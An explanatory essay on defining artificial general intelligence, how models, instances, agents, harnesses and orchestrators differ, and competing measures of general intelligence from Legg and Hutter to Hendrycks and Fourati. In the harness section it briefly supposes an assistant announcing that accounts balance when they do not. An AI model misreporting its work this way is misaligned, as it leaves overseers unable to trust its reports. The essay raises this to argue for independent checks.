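# Defining artificial general intelligence, and whether one central system could create and coordinate specialised AI agents

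## What are AGI, an AI agent and an instance?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can perform many kinds of task, unlike narrow AI, which performs only one, such as playing chess, translating or predicting the shapes of proteins. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, distinguishes the two by whether competence transfers, so that a general system could take on an unfamiliar task without being retrained for it. Researchers still disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be and how well the system must perform them.

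Breadth and skill are separate properties of a machine. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, compares a pocket calculator, which beats every human at arithmetic but does little else, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. These models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Musser wants to separate AGI from superintelligence, meaning an intellect beyond the best human minds, because people have lately confused the two ideas. In a US government document, "superintelligence" may now cover any AI, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the word in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

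### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do a person's job in nearly any phase of industry or warfare, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace people in such work. Gubrud adds that such a machine, unlike a person, could be copied without twenty years of education, and that "armies of them can be networked and harnessed to large, complex problems". Gubrud does not specify who or what would command these armies.

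Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build machines with broad, human-level abilities, and they needed a title. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but thought it better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

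The rejected titles show that the new term was meant to convey breadth. Goertzel dropped the working title, "Real AI", as too provocative. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with a research institute, he conceded that "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". "Strong AI" was already in use, but its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for Deep Blue, the program that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them, not about how broad their abilities are.

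The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Some researchers at the time thought their colleagues had settled for winning at games, as Deep Blue did at chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, took the term as an insult to researchers outside the group that used it, and points out that narrow projects such as game-playing later helped the whole field. Today's language models support her point, since they grew out of training on one specific task, predicting the next word, which turned out to require a lot of knowledge about the world.

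Goertzel never claimed that "general" was exact. Every real system will handle some problems better than others, so generality comes in degrees.

### What a model contains, and what it does not

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a company that makes water pumps asks an AI assistant to prepare its annual report.

The assistant runs on a model, which is a trained neural network. The network is a very large mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training means showing the network text and adjusting the weights until it predicts well what comes next. Understanding Data's *AI Coding Dictionary* explains that this happens once, before anyone uses the model. In ordinary use, the weights don't change, however many reports the model writes.

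What varies from one use to the next is the context, meaning the text and data that the model has to work on at that moment: the request, any instructions, the documents supplied, and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the limit on how much of this it can take in. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a learned function from context to output. With *w* for the weights, *c* for the context and *y* for the output, that gives

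*y* = *f*<sub>w</sub>(*c*)

At the pump company, the model's ability to read a balance sheet and its working knowledge of accounting rules come from *w*. No training text contained last quarter's unpublished sales figures, so they have to enter through *c*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that when the weights are fixed, everything the model does depends on its context window.

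The model also keeps nothing between one use and the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a bare language model "stateless" for this reason. If the finance director closes the session on Monday and opens a new one on Tuesday, the model has no access to Monday's work unless other software saved it and puts it back into the context.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. If the finance director and the company's lawyer each open a session, they are using two instances of the same model.

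### What "copying an AI" means

Copying an AI usually means running the same weights again with a different context, so that one copy computes *f*<sub>w</sub>(*c*₁) and another computes *f*<sub>w</sub>(*c*₂). The copies share every ability that training produced, but each processes only its own context.

Suppose one instance is reviewing the pump company's contracts while another drafts the chairman's letter to shareholders. Both can read a contract equally well because they share the same weights. The first finds that the company sold its Belgian subsidiary in March. The second, with no contracts in its context, writes optimistically about prospects in Belgium. The shared weights don't contain what the first instance found, so a person or some software has to pass it to the second.

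A second instance can also start with a copy of the first one's context and continue from the same point. The two share a history up to the moment of copying and have separate histories afterwards. Even without new material, their outputs may differ, because most systems choose each next word partly at random.

A second instance of a model has the same training as the first but starts without its context, whereas a second human accountant would bring a different education and lessons from other people's mistakes. Gubrud's remark about skipping twenty years of schooling therefore holds for ability, but a new instance has what another picked up on the job only if it is given that context. Instances also share errors from training, so if the model is wrong about how to account for leases, a hundred copies are likely to be wrong about it too.

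### From a model to an agent

An agent is an instance that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Preparing a real annual report, for example, requires opening files, adding up columns, checking the totals against the bank statements and investigating any differences. A model given only the request could produce something that looks like a report but contains invented figures. The AI company Anthropic's guide to its programming assistant, *How Claude Code works*, divides an agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together.

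The harness is the software that makes this possible. It passes the model's requests to other programs, returns the answers to the model, stores notes, and stops the process when it should stop. Engineers use the shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces this shorthand to a series of articles that Trivedy wrote for the software firm LangChain in early 2026. Claude Code, for example, is a harness for the model Claude.

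A stricter definition comes from Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, who requires four elements and defends each by removing it. The annual report shows what would go missing:

- Without a loop of reasoning, action and observation, the assistant writes one draft and stops.
- Without tools, it cannot open the ledger.
- Without management of the context, old search results and half-finished tables pile up until they crowd out the figures that matter.
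- Without controls that do not rely on the model's own word, the assistant can announce that the accounts balance when they do not, and nobody will know.

The last requirement is stricter than the shorthand equation. Many engineers would call a quick demonstration with a loop and some tools an agent, but it would fail Macedo's test. "Harness" also has an older meaning, software that runs a program through a set of standard tests, and the word is sometimes used that way when scores are published.

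### Orchestrators and subagents

One agent may be enough for the pump company, and Macedo's definition does not require more than one. But an agent can also have tools for starting other agents, which let it divide up the work. The agent that splits up the task, starts the others and combines their results is the orchestrator, and the agents it starts are subagents. For the annual report, the orchestrator might start one subagent to reconcile the accounts, another to read a year of board minutes, and a third to check the draft against the disclosure rules. All three could run on the same weights as the orchestrator. Each becomes a specialised agent through what it receives, such as instructions, the relevant files, or access to the accounting software. One of the jobs could also go to a different model with extra training.

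A system's designers decide which agents can communicate with each other. In Anthropic's terminology, subagents run within a single session and report only to the agent that created them. An "agent team" consists of separate sessions under a lead, with a shared task list, and its members can also message one another. With subagents, news of the Belgian sale can reach the writer of the chairman's letter only through the orchestrator, so if the orchestrator leaves it out, the mistake remains. In a team, the agent reading the contracts could tell the writer directly, but only if something in its context indicated that the writer needed to know.

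Engineers have not settled where the harness ends in such an arrangement. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts creating subagents, delegating work and choosing a model for each part as functions of the harness. Macedo treats an orchestrator as a neighbouring component with its own boundary. The pump company has one elaborate agent on the first view, and several agents plus an orchestrator on the second. For the company, this is only a difference in labels, but it matters more when someone asks whether "the system" is generally intelligent.

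### One intelligence at the centre

People often imagine AGI as a larger version of the orchestrator, a single general intelligence that sees everything, decides what needs doing and creates agents as it needs them. In the pump company, such a system would have access to every invoice, contract, e-mail and factory sensor. Nobody would have to request the annual report. When the deadline approached, the system would create one agent for the accounts and another for the legal wording, merge their work and shut them down. If a supplier went bankrupt halfway through, it would create another agent to work out the losses and have the accounts amended before the first draft was finished.

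Today's orchestrators have the same structure on a much smaller scale. An orchestrator works from what is in its context window, much of which consists of subagents' reports about material it has not read. The central system is hypothetical, and the idea assumes that one system can take in everything that matters, that delegating work to helpers is better than doing it alone, and that the helpers will keep to the central system's aims while each works from a different context.

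The term AGI does not imply a centre of this kind. Goertzel and others founded the AGI conferences, held every year since 2008, and kept them open to all approaches. Goertzel told MIRI that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to somebody's favourite method, and the conferences were meant to separate the two. Generality can likewise be separated from organisation. Whether a system is general depends on the range of things it can do, while its organisation depends on how many instances there are, which of them creates the others, and what information passes between them. A single instance might be general without any helpers, and a payroll program that calls a tax program and then a printing program has a centre and subordinates without being general.

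How a system is organised still affects what it can do, and so whether it counts as general. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments without instructions, when it ran in a standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The pump company is a cruder example. The bare model invents figures when asked for an annual report, but the same weights, running as an orchestrator with three subagents and access to the ledger, may produce one fit to send to the auditors. Anyone assessing general intelligence therefore has to decide first whether they are judging the model, the agent or the whole group.

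## Does general intelligence mean succeeding at many tasks or learning new ones efficiently?

After deciding what to judge, an assessor needs a standard to judge it by. Two programs could get identical results on the same hundred professional examinations, even though engineers trained one on thousands of past papers for every subject and the other read a single textbook on each. The programs are equally intelligent if general intelligence means succeeding at many tasks, but the one that read the textbooks is well ahead if it means learning new tasks efficiently.

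Several researchers have tried to settle the matter without making human beings the measure of intelligence.

### Success in every possible environment

The best-known attempt at a definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematics of ideal agents. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compared psychologists' definitions and summarised what they had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

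"Agent" has a wider meaning here than in software engineering, covering anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, and each response includes a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

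The formal definition adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action.
- μ is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
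- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The definition uses the weights 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> because E is infinite, and equal weights on all its environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter based the unequal weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

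An environment with complexity K = 3 has a weight of 2<sup>−3</sup> = 0.125, while one with K = 10 has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.001. An agent that earns the full reward in one environment and nothing elsewhere scores that environment's weight. An agent would therefore have to earn the full reward in 128 environments with K = 10 to match one that did so only in the environment with K = 3.

This is why Deep Blue scores badly. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation, because that program gets some reward wherever there is a simple pattern to exploit.

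Universal intelligence scores an agent on its success, so learning counts only indirectly. An agent that learns slowly misses reward in the meantime, which lowers V. An agent that knew the answers from the start would miss none, and the formula gives no extra credit for working them out. Legg and Hutter accept that even an absurdly large look-up table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well in enough environments.

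### Why nobody can calculate the score

To find K for an environment, one would have to run every program shorter than the shortest one known and check whether any of them also describes the environment. Some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all in advance. A program that has been running for a year might still print the right description, or it might run for ever. A search can therefore find a short description, but in general it cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

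Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. A practical test could sample environments and use a measure of complexity that is computable because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a prototype of such a test. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, cannot be built because it would need the exact value of K for every environment.

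A more damaging problem is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. Mathematicians can ignore this constant for many purposes, but it matters for ranking agents. Suppose another reference machine swaps the complexities of the two environments above, so that the first has K = 10 and the second has K = 3. The agents' scores then swap too, and the agent that was rated about 128 times less intelligent is now rated about 128 times more intelligent.

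Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift, but expected the effect to be small for capable agents if the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large it can be. Leike and Hutter start with any fixed behaviour a computer could carry out, such as always answering "no". They then construct a reference machine that gives great weight to one peculiar environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent answers "no", but gives no further reward once the agent answers anything else. AIXI, calculating with that machine, answers "no" as long as it expects a worthwhile reward for doing so, and therefore never discovers that other answers carry no such penalty. When scored on a different machine, this AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence. The rule "always answer no" comes close to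 the highest on the machine built to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Requiring a natural reference machine does not remove the arbitrary choice, according to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The thesis considers admitting only machines that need a short translator to or from some standard machine, but finds that the choice of standard is then arbitrary. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. These objections do not refute Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, but their formula ranks agents only after someone has decided which environments matter most.

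### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car controlled by AIXI, because AIXI begins with no knowledge of Earth, whereas Google's self-driving system began with a good deal. AIXI would do better than Google's system in environments unrelated to driving. The car's driving skill owes much to what its engineers already knew, so it is not obvious that this skill should count as the car's own intelligence.

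François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, would not give it the credit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at new tasks for the knowledge and practice it uses up. His full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. For a single task and a single course of training, its shape is roughly

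intelligence ≈ (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever the system already had that helps with the task, whether built in by its designers or learned in earlier training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, so a thousand copies of one example count only once. Generalisation difficulty reflects how far the task goes beyond the examples.

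Suppose the pump company wants to diagnose faults from sound recordings, and two systems each identify 90% of the faults in a new model of pump. One needed 10,000 recordings to reach that level and the other needed 100. Both started with the same prior knowledge, worth 50 units on some suitable scale, and each recording adds one unit of experience. Skill and difficulty are the same for both, so only the denominators, prior knowledge plus experience, differ, at 10,050 and 150. The system that needed fewer recordings is therefore 67 times as intelligent on this task, even though both find the same share of faults.

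Suppose a third system applies several hundred diagnostic rules that an engineer wrote by hand. It may also reach 90%, but nearly all of its skill comes from priors, and the intelligence was the engineer's. In Chollet's terms, designers can "buy" skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. His examples include OpenAI Five, a program that beat champion players at the video game Dota 2 after playing against itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. The giant look-up table would have enormous universal intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition. But if the table already holds every situation it will meet, it has nothing to generalise to, and its intelligence is zero by Chollet's measure.

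Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to put the idea into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, limits the puzzles to basic knowledge that everyone has because, it argues, a puzzle written in English would favour whoever had read the most English. The later ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments for the same purpose. These restrictions control how much knowledge a puzzle demands but not how many similar puzzles a system was trained on, so a high score shows skill without showing how much training on similar puzzles went into it.

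*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had raised the difficulty earlier by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Most people would hesitate to answer, because the child learns fast but can do little.

Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on whether general intelligence is defined as succeeding at many tasks or learning new ones efficiently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper checked this claim against several families of definition. A definition based on performance supported it, but one based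 on skill acquisition did not. More capability evidence of the same kind would not reconcile the two definitions, because they measure different quantities.

### Adapting with too little time and knowledge

In 1995, long before Chollet, the AI researcher Pei Wang included efficiency in his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that meets this definition has to act before it has all the facts and before it has finished reasoning. Wang's program, NARS, does this by drawing uncertain conclusions from incomplete evidence and revising them as more arrives.

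Legg and Hutter thought the clause about resources was either unnecessary or wrong. They argued that every real machine has limited resources, so mentioning the limits adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had so much computing power. They also argued that no one would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

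Wang's definition concerns what a system does when it cannot try every solution. It does not divide ability by brain size, so the rat example, though a good objection to that approach, does not apply to it. Legg and Hutter concede in the same paper that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since blindly trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. With unlimited computing power, this would also be quick. Limits on time and computing power therefore separate thinking from exhaustive search, which gives Wang a reason to mention them.

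In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, builds on Wang. He objects that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, measures complexity by program length, which depends on the machine that interprets the program. He writes the success of an AI as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the hardware that runs it, and *f*₃ is the surroundings that determine whether the result counts as success, including any people who judge it. Changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ can turn success into failure even if *f*₁ stays the same. For example, a chess program that wins on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one. Bennett therefore thinks it is pointless to call software intelligent on its own. This raises, in a more radical form, the question of whether to judge the model or the whole agent.

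His alternative compares systems by the tasks they can complete, where a task includes the body, the surroundings and the goal. If system A can complete everything that B can and more, A is more adaptable. For example, a system that can diagnose pumps, draft contracts and translate letters is more adaptable than one that can only diagnose pumps and draft contracts. This comparison doesn't weight environments, so it avoids the dispute over which ones matter most, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A third system that can only draft contracts and compose music can't be ranked against the first, because each can do something the other can't.

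Bennett's threshold for AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose which questions to pursue, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. Success at a fixed list of tasks would not be enough, because research consists largely of tasks that nobody has listed yet. However, this threshold again makes humans the standard of comparison.

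### Whether anything is general

Some researchers think general intelligence cannot exist. They usually cite the No Free Lunch theorem, a family of results associated with David Wolpert and William Macready, who published a well-known version in 1997. Every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen when its performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

For example, suppose a pump either runs or fails on each of four days, which makes sixteen possible histories. If it runs on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, two histories remain, one in which it runs on Thursday and one in which it fails. A sensible learner predicts that it will run, while a perverse learner, which always predicts the opposite of what it has seen, predicts that it will fail. If the two histories count equally, each learner is right in one of them. The same is true whatever the pump does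 on the first three days. The sensible learner has an advantage only if some histories are more likely than others.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem in a wider attack on the idea of AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of its four authors. The paper argues that no system is general, and that people think they are general only because they cannot perceive what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can beat him easily. Bats navigate by echoes far better than any person could. The abilities that feel effortless to people, such as walking and seeing, are the ones that evolved over the longest time.

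Chollet had already given the standard reply to the theorem in 2019. The theorem gives every conceivable problem equal weight, and almost all of these problems are noise. Real-world problems are a small, highly structured subset because the laws of physics are fixed. A pump that has run for three days usually runs on the fourth, so a learner that expects this will consistently outperform one that expects the opposite. The theorem does not apply to universal intelligence either, because that measure weights problems unequally, by 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which favours patterns over noise.

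This reply answers the theorem as an objection to broad ability, but Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for each. Many tasks don't need their own share of energy, so this argument is not decisive. A child who learns to read makes progress on thousands of tasks at once, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. How broad one system's abilities can be therefore depends on how much structure useful tasks have in common, which no theorem about all possible problems can determine.

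Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They are right about that, and the structure of the real world doesn't weaken their point, because chess is highly structured and people are still worse at it than machines. But if generality comes in degrees, as Goertzel allowed, people can be limited and still be far more general than Deep Blue, so the argument refutes only the claim that humans are general without qualification.

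Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's approach, although they reject human performance as the benchmark for progress. They include tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have "utility", because there are infinitely many useless ones, but they leave others to define utility.

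### General at which tasks

Majumdar (2026) addresses that omission in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies four things: the family of tasks, how often each task comes up (the task distribution), how to score performance, and what resources the system may use.

Whether a system passes a test of general intelligence depends on the distribution of tasks, meaning how often each one comes up. If a system scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores, it will pass when tested only on the easier task and fail when tested only on the harder one. Mathematically, this is little more than the fact that an average depends on what goes into it, but many announcements about AGI leave the distribution out.

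A second theorem in the paper concerns fragility, and it is weaker than Majumdar's summary suggests. Suppose a definition requires success on 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they come up. If a system fails at any task, making that task common enough will push the system below the line. Majumdar describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small, but his proof uses one larger than the failure rate the definition allows, here 5%. The change actually needed is smaller for systems closer to the line. A system that fails on 4.9% of tasks no longer qualifies if about 0.1% of the weight moves to a task it cannot do, while one that fails on 1% can absorb a shift of about 4%.

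Majumdar's own definition requires both success and learning. Among its nine conditions, "breadth" requires adequate performance on most tasks drawn from the distribution, and "adaptivity" requires the system to become competent at a newly drawn task after limited practice. A third, "transfer", requires that earlier tasks make later ones easier, which rules out a collection of separate skills. The two programs in the hundred-examinations example might tie on breadth but differ on adaptivity and transfer.

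The older definitions make the same choices, though not always openly. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reference machine determines how much each environment counts. Chollet chooses the human scope of tasks, which is why he describes people as general only in a limited sense. For the pump company, a suitable distribution might be a year of its own office work, with an hour allowed for each job. A system could be general by that standard and still fail at a hospital's work, or at the same office work with only a minute for each job.

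## Should human ability or economic value be the yardstick?

Anyone who finds Majumdar's four choices hard to make can base them on humans, as most everyday definitions do. Some of these definitions compare a machine with what human minds can do, and others with the work people are paid for.

### Levels measured in percentiles

The best-known scale comes from a Google DeepMind group that included Legg. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, argued against treating AGI as a single finishing line and proposed five levels of performance instead:

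- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "Competent": at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert": at or above the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso"): at or above the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than every human.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue is at Level 4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at Level 5, but both are narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general but only at Level 1. They reached Level 2 at writing short essays and simple programs, but a general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A general system must also be able to learn new skills.

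Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled" adults, so they would judge its written English against adults who are fluent in English. This is a harder test than a comparison with all adults. Suppose one adult in fifty can translate technical German, and a system translates it better than half of those people. Among translators it is at the 50th percentile, which is Level 2. Among all adults it is at the 99th percentile, which is Level 4, because it beats the 98% who cannot translate technical German and half of the remaining 2%.

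They are much less exact about breadth. They expect the necessary share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also fail at some things, and they leave the list of tasks to whoever builds the test.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that this scale has only two settings for generality, although generality comes in degrees. On it, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a self-driving car both count as narrow, even though the car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead put AlphaGo at G.1, for a single task, and a Waymo car at G.2, for a group of closely related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 reached G.3 because it worked across several domains. A G.4 system could handle most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system all of them.

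The objection is fair, but the new scale has the opposite weakness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, notes that Morris and colleagues grade how well a system performs, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how many tasks it masters and how varied they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no percentile for mastery, so whether a system has mastered a task is a matter of opinion. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and more capable model that could operate a computer, the same generality grade as ChatGPT-3.5, G.3. The two models differ only in the separate ratings for qualities such as autonomy. A measure of generality therefore needs two numbers, one for how well a system performs and one for the range of tasks it can do.

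### A score out of 100

In October 2025 a large group of researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, tried to reduce the question to one number. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and quality of its thinking.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to decide what that thinking consists of. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of research in which they gave people many tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at recalling lists of words are usually also good at recalling lists of digits, both tasks probably draw on the same ability. The theory sorts these abilities into broad groups, and most major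 IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
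| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
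| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so readers can infer little about newer models from these totals.

The zero scores for memory storage come from tasks that any office worker does without noticing. One is to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week. An accountant at the pump company would remember the discussion, but a model on its own retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues regard software that compensates for this as a way of hiding the gap.

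The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 represents mastery of all ten domains, which many university graduates lack. The percentage is also less exact than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but no fixed set of questions. Two careful graders could therefore give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

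### When an average hides a gap

A system that scores 9 out of 10 in all ten domains gets a total of 90. So does one that scores 10 in nine domains and 0 in memory storage, even though it cannot keep anything it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues use the second case as a warning about their own score. They compare the missing ability to amnesia and recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

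A total score is a better summary of a person's abilities than of a machine's. People who do well in one domain tend to do well in the others, so someone with a high total rarely scores zero in any domain. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and those abilities may not be correlated in the same way in a neural network.

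Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a formula that penalises such gaps. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, then

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*₁<sup>p</sup> + … + *s*₁₀<sup>p</sup>) ÷ 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He replaces zeros with one millionth because a zero would make some of these calculations impossible.

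The system with 90% in every domain scores 90% at every value of *p*. The system with nine perfect scores and no memory storage gets 90% at *p* = 1, 81% at *p* = 0.5, 25% at *p* = 0 and practically nothing at *p* = −1. Its final score is about 38%. By the same method, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's figure for GPT-5's ordinary average.

Fourati thinks the lower numbers are more realistic because they are closer to results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of Chollet's test. The similarity is weak evidence because there is no reason for the share of puzzles a system solves to match the share of human abilities it has.

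The formula also depends heavily on the number that replaces zero. Using one thousandth instead of one millionth doubles the forgetful system's geometric mean from 25% to 50%, although the system is no better. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The ordinary average rises by three points, to 61%, but the final score on his measure rises from 24% to about 55%. Most of GPT-5's penalty therefore came from one zero, and its unevenness elsewhere lowered its score only a little.

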